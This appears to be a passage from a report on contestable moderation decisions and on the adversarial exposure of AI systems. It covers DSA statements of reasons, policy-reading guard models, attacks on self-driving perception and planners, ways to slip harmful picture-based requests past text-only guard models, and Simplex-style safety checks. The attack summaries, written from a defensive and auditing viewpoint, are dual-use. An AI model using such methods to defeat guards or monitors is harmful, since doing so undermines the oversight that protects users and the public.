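7. Appeal. Someone looks again and leaves an outcome.

The social network Bluesky publishes its moderation labels in an open data stream, which makes its moderation stack unusually visible. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes nine main labels. Classifiers from the company Hive assign six of them, including "nudity" and "graphic media", and human moderators assign "rude", "intolerance" and "threat". Users can see which label a post received and read a short description of that label. The detailed rules that the human moderators follow are not public, so someone whose post is labelled "rude" cannot find out exactly what Bluesky counts as rude.

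Majumdar and colleagues also judged a sample of 1,000 labelled posts, balanced across the nine labels. They considered 83.7% of the posts unsafe, so on their reading of the policy, about one in six should not have had any label.

### A cartoon in the wrong bank

A Facebook user posted a cartoon depicting police violence in Colombia. Meta had wrongly added the cartoon to one of the Media Matching Service banks it uses for the matching step, so the system removed the post. The Oversight Board, an independent body Meta created to review its moderation decisions, found that the cartoon broke none of Facebook's rules and overturned the removal.

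Other people had posted the same cartoon. According to a Board statement quoted in Popular Science's *Facebook’s automated image removal system is flawed, says Oversight Board*, 215 users appealed and 98% won, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the Board. Each successful appeal restored one post without removing the bank entry that caused the removals.

The cartoon shows why a true statement of fact isn't always enough. "Your picture matches an item in our bank" would have been correct every time, so no user could have disputed it. The mistake was someone's earlier judgement that the cartoon belonged in the bank. To contest that judgement, a user would need to know which rule the cartoon had supposedly broken and what in the drawing had broken it.

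The Board was also concerned that Meta did not measure the accuracy of its banks for each policy. It recommended that Meta reassess stored items when users often win appeals against their removal, and limit how long a wrongly stored item can stay in a bank. Meta replied in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* that it was testing a "hygiene sweep" that uses appeals to find common causes of wrongful removals. Appeals can therefore help engineers as well as users if someone traces them to the step that failed.

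### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes several of these expectations legal duties. Under Article 17, a platform that restricts a user's content must send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must give the facts and circumstances behind the decision, the legal or contractual ground, an explanation of why the content breaches it, any use of automated tools, and the ways to appeal. The platform must therefore give both a rule and a fact, but Article 17 doesn't require it to give a threshold.

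The statement must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible". Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) point out in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* that the law provides no benchmark for this, so platforms in effect decide how much detail to give.

Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise complaint handling, and the platform may not decide complaints by automated means alone. Article 24(5) requires platforms to send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. Under Article 37, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit at least once a year.

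### The quality of reasons in the public database

Each entry in the database has up to 35 fields. The most informative compulsory field is a category, which the platform picks from a list of 17. Fourteen of these name a type of harm or illegal content, such as scams or animal welfare, and three are catch-alls. More than 99.8% of statements cite a breach of the platform's own terms instead of a law. These statements can still be specific, since a platform's terms can be more precise than a statute.

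However, the list of categories encourages vagueness. It includes a catch-all, "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions", with subcategories such as nudity and age restrictions that overlap with more specific categories elsewhere on the list. Because a breach of any specific rule in the terms is also a breach of the terms, a platform can accurately choose the catch-all, and the list doesn't require it to choose the narrower category.

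Ranucci and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to sort passages from the terms of 31 large services into the 17 categories, and 21.4% of the assignments were to the catch-all. This is weaker evidence than the wording of the list, because a human annotator agreed with only about 30% of the model's assignments to specific categories in a test sample.

Earlier research found that nearly half of the platforms examined gave no meaningful information beyond the compulsory category, and that the free-text explanations were often formulaic. TikTok took almost 350 times as many moderation actions per user as X, but its reasons were not correspondingly more or less detailed. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) also reports that social media platforms formally comply but leave out many optional details.

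Platforms don't always report consistently even on whether a machine made the decision. According to research cited in *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025), Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their own transparency reports but recorded no fully automated actions in the database. The EU has since issued rules to harmonise transparency reporting. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the eight largest social platforms after that change. Ranucci and colleagues report that the platforms still follow different procedures, and the researchers recommend making more of the fields compulsory.

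These findings concern database entries, which may be less informative than the notices that users receive. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) graded 25 real entries from 25 platforms against ten questions but did not examine the statements sent to users. The entries also exclude the moderated content for privacy reasons, so an outsider can't check whether a specific reason is true, but can see when a reason is generic.

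### What the audits add

Auditors can look inside a platform, so in principle they could compare notices with posts. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that 19 very large platforms and search engines underwent audits in 2024, and that almost every audit report contained negative conclusions. An analysis by the audit firm KPMG (2026) found that positive opinions rose from 72% to 79% the following year, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. These figures combine many duties, so they don't show that platforms now give better reasons. An auditor could also approve fairly generic notices, because Article 17 has no benchmark for precision.

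The audit report that X (2024) published lists Article 17 among the duties covered, but it leaves out any duty for which the auditor had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a missing opinion should not be read as a favourable one. The auditor, FTI Consulting, was relatively critical of X. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that X then hired a different firm, BDO, instead of working to implement FTI's recommendations. X may have had other reasons for the change, but a platform that chooses and pays its auditor can replace a critical one.

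### Models that read a written policy

A conventional classifier learns from thousands of posts that people have labeled as violating a policy or not, without receiving the policy itself. A policy-reading model receives the policy text together with the post and uses the policy to classify the post. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two freely downloadable models of this kind, which return a conclusion and the reasoning that led to it. A gaming forum, for example, could give them a policy on cheating without collecting example posts.

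Such a model can name a rule and a fact in ordinary words, so it looks well suited to writing reasons that a user can contest. Its success depends partly on picking the right rule. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the models received several policies at once and an answer counted as correct only if the label for every policy was right. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%. This test is hard because a model that judged each of ten policies correctly 93% of the time, with independent errors, would get all ten right only about 48% of the time. On a simpler set of moderation examples, both models had an F1 score of 82.9%.

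*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could name exactly the rules that a chatbot conversation had broken. It used 1,000 invented conversations, each with three policies of increasing difficulty. The easiest policy had about 16 independent rules. The next added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest expressed similar rules in made-up concepts that the model had to learn from the policy. The table shows how often each model named all the broken rules and no others.

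| Model and method | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | Made-up concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

A typical conversation broke five to seven rules, so a model could miss one and still be mostly right. The drop in the second column matters most for appeals, because users often appeal by claiming an exception, such as satire or quotation. When a policy contained exceptions, most models made more errors on those than on any other type of rule. GPT-5.5 also sometimes treated a statement that the chatbot had quoted or denied as if the chatbot had endorsed it. A user who saw that error in a rationale could correct it immediately. Judging one rule at a time helped the smaller model considerably, but it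 requires a platform to run the model once per rule.

Majumdar and colleagues compared policy-reading models with Bluesky's own system on 1,000 random posts, of which they considered 2.7% unsafe. The best model, Gemini 3.5, had an F1 score of 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's system. Gemini found 67% of the unsafe posts, while Bluesky's system found 12%. But the annotators judged 45% of the posts Gemini flagged to be safe, and none of the posts Bluesky's system flagged. The percentages are rough because the sample had so few unsafe posts, but they suggest that a platform could catch far more harmful posts while also giving more users good grounds for an appeal.

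The stated rule can also depend on which model the platform uses. Majumdar and colleagues asked two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, to cite the parts of Bluesky's policy that supported their decisions. For a crude insult aimed at Christ and at the reader, Gemma focused on the attack on Christians and chose "intolerance", while Qwen focused on the language and chose "rude". When the models disagreed, two of the researchers independently judged which had decided better, and their agreement was only slightly above chance (0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Gemma cited only about half of the policy's 177 rules in the sample the researchers examined.

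### Changing the wording and changing the policy

A model should reach the same verdict under two policies that have the same meaning. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested this on models that judge the actions of AI agents, a different task from moderating posts but one that uses written policies in the same way. The study moved the exceptions from the middle of the policy to a separate section at the front, and three annotators confirmed that the meaning had not changed. For one small model, DeepSeek-V3.2, this reversed 9.1% of verdicts beyond the rate at which verdicts changed when an identical prompt was repeated. A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no extra reversals, but its answers to identical prompts still disagreed 6.3% of the time.

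The same models changed between 32% and 71% of their verdicts when the researchers actually changed the policy, replacing a strict one with a lenient one. All but one of the 516 changes were from unsafe to safe. The wording of a policy therefore acts as a threshold, which is lower for "any violation" than for "clear and significant violations". A platform that publishes its policy lets users see that difference, but not exactly where the model's threshold lies.

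Older and smaller models can be sensitive to details that have nothing to do with the policy. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" in a multiple-choice prompt raised the share of harmful items that Gemma-2-9B missed on one benchmark from 6% to 46%. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that natural paraphrases of the posts reversed half of the confident "unsafe" verdicts from one version of Llama Guard 3, but only 0.25% of its confident "safe" verdicts.

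In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight models on 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed as expressions of pride or friendship. Only models that received their policy in the prompt could be steered. Adding explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use changed the models' justifications more than their decisions. An appeal that persuades a platform to clarify its policy may therefore lead to a better-worded notice without reversing the removal. The models were mostly from 2024, and newer ones may respond better.

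Editing a policy text is still much faster than retraining a classifier. To retrain, a platform has to write the new rule, relabel enough examples, train the model and test it. Until it finishes, the classifier enforces the old rule while users can read only the new one, so users who base an appeal on the published text are citing a rule that the classifier didn't apply. A policy-reading model can have the exact published text in its prompt from the first day. The platform should still run regression tests, since even moving an exception within the text can change verdicts.

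OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Its reasoning models are also slow and expensive, so in areas such as self-harm OpenAI uses small classifiers to select material and a reasoning model to review it. Putting a platform's policy in the prompt also doesn't enable every guard model to apply it well. Llama Guard 4's F1 score on the random Bluesky posts rose from 0.14 to 0.24 when it received Bluesky's policy in place of its own, but the general-purpose model it was built from scored 0.44.

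A third approach is to decide by precedent. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CaseLaw, a system developed at the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. It turns a post into a structured description and finds the 16 most similar past cases. Each case that is similar enough counts as a vote for its label, and a post with no sufficiently similar case goes to a person. Moderators change the policy by relabeling the affected cases.

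The researchers collected 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women and set aside 5,000 for testing. A policy change added exemptions, such as one for expressing regret about a lost relationship, and altered the correct label of 10,000 of the 50,000 posts. The table gives precision averaged over four risk levels. Precision is the share of posts assigned to a level that belonged there.

| System | Before the change | After the change |
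|---|---|---|
| General model with policy information in its prompt | 49.8% | 45.9% |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2% | 65.1% |
| CaseLaw | 84.6% | 82.9% |

The fine-tuned model lost 12 points but remained well ahead of the general model. CaseLaw lost less than two. Its library held 40,000 labelled posts from the same collection, with the affected labels updated, so part of its advantage probably comes from relevant examples of the new policy. The comparison therefore doesn't show that precedents work better than retraining on the same new labels. Precedents do offer a different kind of contestable reason, because a user who could see them could argue that her post differed from them. Before showing them, a platform would have to address the privacy of the people who wrote those earlier posts.

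### The cartoon under a policy-reading model

If Facebook had used gpt-oss-safeguard, a policy-reading model, on the Colombian cartoon, the model would have needed a description of the drawing because it accepts only text. That description might have left out the deciding detail, as captions do in other filters. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a later model that accepts pictures and a custom policy. In its reasoning mode, this model writes a short rationale and cites the violated categories before it gives a verdict.

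Such a model might have concluded that the cartoon praised police violence and therefore broke a rule against glorifying it. That would have been as wrong as the match, and the model could easily have repeated the mistake with every copy. But the user could have answered that the cartoon criticised the police, or that the rule allowed criticism. The table shows what a user could learn from each system if the platform shared all the information it had.

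| System | Rule | Fact | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching bank | The policy the stored item was filed under | That the picture matches the item | How close a match must be |
| Classifier for one type of harm | A category, such as "graphic media" | A score, but not what in the picture caused it | A numerical cut-off |
| Policy-reading model | A specific rule, though perhaps the wrong one | A written claim about the post | The wording of the policy, as the model interprets it |

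Platforms and developers often withhold some of the information a user needs to contest a decision. Chance and Chang note that OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, a conventional moderation service, has public categories and gives a score for each, but has no visible decision boundary. Some policy-reading models also produce less information to pass on. *LPG* (2026) describes one whose final output is a verdict with the numbers of the violated rules, such as "unsafe, policy 3", which doesn't tell the user what in the content broke the rule. Developers can also switch off the written reasoning in *AdaGuard* (2026) to save time. Even when a model gives a rationale, its verdict may not have depended on it. OpenAI also warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can include language that doesn't reflect the policy it was given.

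A pipeline records what a platform needs to give a user a contestable reason, but the platform doesn't have to use it. The upload filter that blocked the school gate photograph recorded the caption, the category and the blocking rule, yet the platform can still tell the teacher only that she broke its terms. Adding the transcribed words and the name of the rule to the notice would take very little work, and it would tell her that the dispute was about the sentence "See you all on Monday".

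## Exposure to deliberate manipulation

Unlike the teacher, who wants the upload filter to read her photograph correctly, someone posting a real threat wants it to misread their post. A system's adversarial surface is the set of points where someone can deliberately push it towards a wrong decision. For the upload filter, these include the picture and any text posted with it.

The number of these points is a poor measure of the danger, because some are hard to reach and others have little effect. For each one, an auditor also needs to find out how much an attacker would have to know about the system and whether an error introduced there would change the final decision.

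### Entry points, knowledge and effect

The most obvious way to manipulate a self-driving car is to change what its cameras see, such as by putting a sticker on a road sign, but attackers can also use the behaviour of other road users. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) reports that the end-to-end models UniAD and VAD drove well in steady simulated traffic but much worse when surrounding vehicles behaved in ways designed to cause trouble, even though nobody had altered an image. Models that take instructions in words can also be manipulated through those instructions. *ICR-Drive* (2026) examines this in simulation because a misread instruction can lead to more errors as the drive goes on. A taxonomy by the US standards agency, NIST (2025), also classifies attacks by when they happen in a system's life. For example, someone may have tampered with the training data long before the decision an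 auditor is examining.

*UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker has full access to its structure and learned numbers, a grey-box attacker has partial access, and a black-box attacker has none. Black-box attackers can still use a similar model to prepare a manipulation that may also work on the real one. White-box tests therefore show roughly the worst case, while black-box tests are closer to what a stranger could do to a car whose software is secret.

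The effect of an attack on the car's decision is the hardest part to measure. *SoK* (2022), a survey of security research on driving systems, describes two gaps between fooling a model and causing a crash. First, an attacker who can put a sticker on a sign doesn't directly control the pixel values that the model receives. Second, even if the model misses the sign, the car may still stop, because the miss happened too far away to matter or because a later stage corrected it. An attack's success rate against a detector therefore measures the vulnerability of only that component, and an auditor assessing the whole car needs a test that includes the rest of the system.

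### Which design should be more exposed

The argument that pipelines are more exposed rests on three claims:

- Every stage and every interface is another place to introduce an error.
- The decision is right only if every stage is right.
- The stages fail independently of one another.

If three stages are each right 95% of the time, the decision is right 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 86% of the time. A monolithic model that is right 87% of the time would do better.

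Adding stages doesn't always give an outsider more places to attack. Someone with a sticker can alter what the camera sees but can't directly edit the object list, which exists only inside the car's computer. The interface between stages also limits what an attacker can pass on. A false entry in an object list can only name an object that the list allows, whereas a caption can carry the uploader's own words into the text classifier.

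Independence is a poor assumption when someone is trying to cause an error, because they can target the weakest stage. If a manipulation cuts one stage's accuracy from 95% to 30% and leaves the other two at 95%, the chain is right 27% of the time instead of 86%, assuming no later stage can correct the error.

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) shows why that condition matters. In its model, a perception failure leads to an accident only if the driving policy, which chooses how the car responds, also mishandles the same hazard. Let q be the probability that perception fails, a the probability of an accident when it does, and b the probability when it doesn't. Then

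P(accident) = q × a + (1 − q) × b

Suppose q is 1%, a is 20% and b is 1%. The probability of an accident is then about 1.2%, and most of it comes from cases where perception worked. The study likewise found that safety depended mostly on the policy's failure rate, because perception seldom failed. But an attacker can make perception fail often. If q rises to 90%, the probability of an accident rises to about 18%, nearly all of it from cases where perception failed. So a, which has little effect on safety in ordinary driving, can determine how well a car withstands manipulation.

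The opposing argument is that end-to-end models are more exposed:

- A jointly trained model provides one differentiable path from input to decision, so the calculation that training uses to improve the decision can also show an attacker which small changes to the input would worsen it.
- The attacker has the model, or one similar enough.
- Nothing after the model corrects its output.

*Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) tested four planners for which all three claims hold. Each planner scores a fixed set of candidate paths and chooses the one with the highest score, without then checking it geometrically for collisions. In white-box tests on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths in recorded scenes, small changes to one camera's image led to collision rates of 25.8% to 50.7%. Two of the planners included learned scores for collision risk, but computed them from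 the same image features, so the manipulation could shift those scores too.

These results are strong evidence about planners of this kind, but a developer can add the missing check, so its absence isn't a consequence of end-to-end training. Pipelines also have differentiable paths. The camera detector is usually a neural network, and an attacker who has a copy can calculate how to fool it, but can't easily calculate how that error will pass through tracking and hand-written rules.

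Some direct evidence suggests that attacks aimed at the final decision do more harm. In *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) added disturbances inside UniAD and VAD. Those aimed at the final plan did the most damage, and those aimed at each module's own task did the least. They assumed an attacker with access to the connections between modules, which someone at the roadside would not have.

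### When a fooled detector doesn't fool the car

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Wang, Luo and colleagues examined published methods for hiding stop signs from detectors. They filmed altered signs on a real road, measured how often four detectors missed them, and fed those rates into a simulated car with tracking, planning and control. The methods hid the sign in 5.2% to 71.2% of cases. In ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph, the car never ran the sign.

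The tracker had compensated for the detection errors by keeping objects on record through brief gaps. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to stop. One attack method often hid the sign at long range, but the detector still found it 90.4% of the time at 15 to 20 metres, so the tracker had the sign on record before the car had to brake. The average attack success rate covered all distances, although misses mattered only at some of them.

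This protection was accidental. When the researchers designed their manipulation around the whole car instead of the detector, violations rose from zero to about 70% of runs on average. An existing method for hiding pedestrians had already caused collisions in 0% to 100% of runs, depending on the detector and the speed. An auditor should therefore test whether a later stage absorbs errors instead of assuming that pipelines generally do this.

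Published methods for hiding traffic signs worked less often on commercial cars than on research models. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested these methods on four car models from leading US brands, without access to the software. Two of the 30 combinations of car, sign and method had an effect, a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. However, some of the methods worked every time against certain functions.

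The researchers think memory may be a major reason. Once these cars detect a sign, they remember its type and position until they have passed it, so an attacker who wants to hide the sign has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. If there are ten such moments and the attacker has an independent 90% chance at each, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

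Memory can absorb some errors, but it prolongs false sign detections, because a single one is enough for the car to remember a sign that isn't there. An attacker with a 10% chance of causing a false detection at each of ten moments succeeds 65% of the time.

Errors sometimes pass through an entire pipeline without any attacker. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) generated difficult scenes for Baidu's modular system Apollo. In one, perception never detected a deer at an intersection and the car hit it. In another crash, perception detected the obstacle 45% of the time during the last four seconds before impact, and reliably only in about the last half second. Trackers and planners cannot compensate when perception misses an object entirely or detects it too late for the car to stop.

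### Tests of end-to-end driving models

Many systems that researchers call end-to-end also have ordinary software after the learned model. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested three such systems in the CARLA simulator by placing printed patterns in the scene. They had access to the learned models but did not use the surrounding code to design the patterns. Patterns meant to stop the car worked on all three systems.

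Patterns meant to steer the car off course failed, even when they changed the model's output. In one system, TCP, the model's intended direction changed, but a rule compared it with the next point on the GPS route and overrode it. When the researchers switched off TCP's rules, the car left its lane. In another system, NEAT, the car stayed on course even without the rules, probably because of the controller that turns a planned path into steering. The GPS rule gave no similar protection against unnecessary stops, because a stationary car can still be pointing the right way.

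Most studies of end-to-end models report how much a manipulation worsens overall driving. CARLA's driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction. A car that finishes the route scores 60 if it hits one other vehicle and 70 if it runs one red light.

| Source | System | Test and measure | Undisturbed | Manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | UniAD | CARLA driving score | 39.4 | 37.9 |
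| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | VAD | CARLA driving score | 37.7 | 25.6 |
| Sahu and colleagues | Transfuser | CARLA driving score, one route | 100 | 0.1 to 100; median 22 |
| Sahu and colleagues | Interfuser | CARLA driving score, one route | 74.2 | 1.5 to 100; median 60 |
| Bouzidi and colleagues | Four planners | NAVSIM collision rate | – | 25.8% to 50.7% |

The figures for Transfuser and Interfuser come from *AD²*, in which Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) disturbed the camera images in 18 ways but left the other sensors alone. The researchers attribute Interfuser's smaller losses to its safety controller, which restricts its actions. The controller also made the car so cautious that it ran out of time on the undisturbed route, yet it scored 100 in three of the 18 disturbed runs. Such swings are partly due to chance because the test used only one route.

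The attackers in that study knew nothing about either model, and some of the worst results came from plain blurring. These results are weak evidence for the argument about differentiable paths, because blurred images would also harm a pipeline's camera detector. None of the studies in the table applied the same manipulation to a classical pipeline and an end-to-end model with the same sensors, so they can't show which design is more exposed.

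Results from recorded drives can rank models in the wrong order. On the nuScenes recordings, black-box manipulation increased the average error in UniAD's planned path from 1.08 metres to between 1.93 and 2.23, depending on which model was used to prepare the manipulation. VAD's error rose only from 0.73 metres to between 0.76 and 1.21. But in CARLA, where the car had to carry out its plans, VAD's score fell by 12 points and UniAD's by less than two. VAD's success rate in emergency braking fell from 14.5% to zero. UniAD may have lost less partly because it drove poorly to begin with, completing only 4% of merges.

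*UniAda* reports average steering errors of 3.5 to 29 degrees, but these also come from recordings, so they need similar caution. The tests on TCP show that a wrong steering prediction may not change how the car steers.

Training on manipulated images helped both models. VAD's driving score under attack rose from 25.6 to 35.4, close to its undisturbed score. However, planning on clean images became less accurate, and VAD's average error rose from 0.73 to 1.08 metres. A developer who reports only the score under attack leaves out this loss of accuracy.

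*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) studied how ordinary disturbances such as glare and raindrops affect real vehicles. Camera disturbances often caused abrupt steering, while lidar disturbances made detection gradually worse. Failures clustered on particular stretches of the route. The paper concludes that tests on datasets and in simulation are necessary but not sufficient.

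### Manipulating guard models

The difference between a component and a system is easier to measure for guard models, because a chatbot may refuse a harmful request that its guard has missed. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted the guards' blocks and the chatbot's own refusals separately in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. Their guards replaced the chatbot's answer with a fixed sentence, so they could identify every block by searching the log for an exact match.

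Two text-only guards blocked 100 and 81 of 100 harmful requests sent as text, but none of the same requests sent as pictures. GuardReasoner-VL, which receives both text and pictures, blocked 99 in each format. The text-only guards missed the picture requests because they never received the pictures. They also let every harmless picture through, so they could look accurate in a test that counted only false alarms.

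With one chatbot, the choice of guard made little difference to the total number of refusals. The system with the multimodal guard refused all 100 requests that came as pictures, and the system with a text-only guard refused 91. But the multimodal guard made 99 of its system's refusals, while the text-only guard made none. A second chatbot refused less often on its own and gave harmful answers to 60% of the requests. Text-only guards left that figure about the same, and the multimodal guard cut it to 2%. A platform with a text-only guard could therefore lose most of its protection by replacing the first chatbot with the second.

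Caption-based designs give the text stage some information about the picture, but tests can exaggerate how robust they are. ECSO, which answers again from a caption when it judges its first answer harmful, appeared to cut successful attacks on one chatbot by as much as 63 percentage points. But that test gave ECSO the plain version of a request the attacker had disguised. When ECSO received only what an attacker would send, the reduction was 3 points, which could be due to chance. Across seven combinations of chatbot and attack, it reduced successful attacks by 15 to 27 points in three and had no clear effect in four. An auditor should check what each stage received during a robustness test.

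Harmful material is harder to get through layered guards, because any one of them can block a request. If two guards make errors independently and each misses 20% of harmful material, only 4% gets past both. But if each also wrongly blocks 5% of harmless material, together they block almost 10% of it. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) shows that attackers can also push multimodal guards into blocking harmless input. An attacker with that aim has to fool only one of the layered guards, just as a single false detection is enough to make a car store a sign in memory.

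### Finding evidence of manipulation afterwards

A stage record is most useful when an auditor can compare two entries that should agree. Wong and colleagues logged both the model's intended direction and the steering command. On a straight road, the manipulated direction pointed left while the command kept the car in its lane. The log therefore revealed a failed attempt that nobody watching the car would have noticed. A model that outputs steering commands directly doesn't produce two such entries to compare.

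A false entry in a stage record can look exactly like a true one, so the auditor has to check it against independent evidence. Written reasoning is not a safe substitute, because an attacker may corrupt the explanation as well as the driving. *ReasonBreak* (2026) reports simulated attacks on two driving models that explain their plans. Attacks on the planned path succeeded in 72% of cases for Alpamayo 1 and 48% for Alpamayo 1.5, and attacks on the meaning of the stated reasoning succeeded in 40% to 62%.

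Comparing sensors doesn't require a pipeline. The detector in *AD²* looks for inconsistencies between three overlapping cameras and between consecutive images, without using any output from the driving model. It correctly classified all 4,450 test samples as normal or as one of three kinds of manipulation. But it was trained on the same three kinds, and the attackers did not know it existed. A method trained only on normal images could partly distinguish blurred images from normal ones, but not the other two kinds of manipulation. A perfect score on known manipulations is therefore weak evidence that the detector would recognise a new one.

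A robot's camera images can also be compared with the arm movements measured by sensors in its joints. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) uses disagreement between the two to detect manipulated images and intervene. Across three attacks and four groups of simulated tasks, the robot succeeded in 0% to 7% of attempts without the defence and 42% to 73% with it. A car could store similar evidence, such as its wheel speeds, whether its software is a pipeline or an end-to-end model.

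With a monolithic model, the auditor usually has only the inputs and the commands. If the manipulation was a sticker on a sign, it should be visible in the footage. Rerunning the model on the footage with the sticker edited out can then show that the sticker caused the error, but not that the person who put it there meant to cause one.

Changes too small for people to see are harder to find. If someone alters the images between the camera and the network, an auditor's ability to detect it depends on where the car records them. If the car records them after the alteration, replaying them reproduces the wrong command, so the event looks like an ordinary mistake. If it records them before the alteration, replay produces a different command from the one the car issued, which may indicate tampering but can also have an innocent cause. A pipeline whose stages are all learned has the same weakness,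 so its developer should store the input both as it leaves the sensor and as it reaches the model.

### Reasons that also inform attackers

If a platform tells someone which words it took as a threat, that person can change them and try again. This is a reasonable objection to the detailed notices that help honest users appeal.

Attackers can already learn much of this from the verdict, though. Someone with many accounts can post variations and see which ones get through, whereas the teacher has only one photograph and doesn't want to experiment. A vague notice therefore hinders her more than it hinders a persistent attacker. The platform can also name the rule and the fact without giving the model's score. A score would show an attacker whether each change was bringing the post closer to approval, even while the platform kept blocking it.

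The risk also depends on whether the defence must stay secret to work. To check TCP and NEAT, Wong and colleagues replaced the model's intended direction with a constant left turn. The cars still stayed in their lanes, so even complete control over the model's steering output did not defeat the protection. The detector in *AD²* has no comparable result against attackers who know how it works, so its developer has a stronger reason to keep the details private.

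A platform could withhold the score from users but let an independent reviewer see it during an appeal. The notice to the teacher would say only that the platform read "See you all on Monday" as a threat.

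## End-to-end models with a separate safety check

The GPS rule that overrode TCP's misled model is a small example of a separate safety check. Several companies now describe self-driving systems that do this on a larger scale, with a learned model that proposes a path and a separate validation layer that can reject it. A chatbot with a guard model is similar, and its fallback is a fixed refusal.

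A simple validation layer appeals to auditors because they may not need to understand the learned model. If the layer stops every dangerous proposal, it matters much less how the model arrived at it. But the layer has to recognise the danger, even when whatever misled the model could mislead the layer too.

### The Simplex architecture

The design comes from industrial control. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented Simplex as a way to replace software in a running factory or radar system without risking a failure. Simplex keeps a trusted controller alongside the new one. The standard protection had been to run copies of a program on several computers and use the majority's output, but copies share every design error, and voting makes upgrades awkward. Upgrading a minority of the computers doesn't change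 the output, while upgrading the majority lets any new bug control it. In a demonstration of Simplex, visitors could add any bug to software that balanced an upright pendulum, and control got no worse than before.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the logic with a sorting example. Suppose programmers have proved that a slow program sorts correctly but can't verify a faster, more complicated one. They can still use the fast program if a small trusted component lets it only rearrange the items, and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list. The final answer is always right, even if a person does the sorting in place of the fast program. This works because checking the order takes only one pass and is much easier than sorting.

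Driving has no equivalent of a sorted list, since nobody can specify the correct command for every moment. Simplex therefore uses an easier test and checks whether the trusted controller could still handle the situation after the command. It rejects commands that might lead to instability and accepts the rest. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one derived from the 747's. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the older, simpler one can handle.

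### Deciding when to override

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares Simplex to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. Deciding when the instructor should take over is difficult, because waiting until a rule is broken is too late. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph, which hasn't hit anything yet but which no controller could stop in time.

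A state is recoverable if the fallback, starting from there, can keep the system within its limits from then on. For a car heading towards a stationary obstacle, with speed v, distance d and braking a, that means

v² / (2a) ≤ d

The switching logic has to apply this test to the state the car will be in at the next check. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres from a stopped lorry, and can brake at 7 metres per second squared. It needs 28.6 metres to stop, so it is still recoverable. The learned model's next command would hold that speed for another tenth of a second, leaving only 28 metres. The logic rejects the command and the fallback brakes immediately. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common version that adds a margin based on how much the state could change in one time step and switches as soon as the system enters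 that margin.

By the time its software registered an emergency, Uber's car in Tempe could no longer avoid the crash. A Simplex check could have braked earlier, but only if it had received a prediction that the pedestrian would be in the car's lane. The check's formula is simple, but perception and prediction have to supply the distance it uses.

The system also needs a rule for returning control to the learned model. Some designs return control as soon as the state is safe again, and others wait for a separate release condition.

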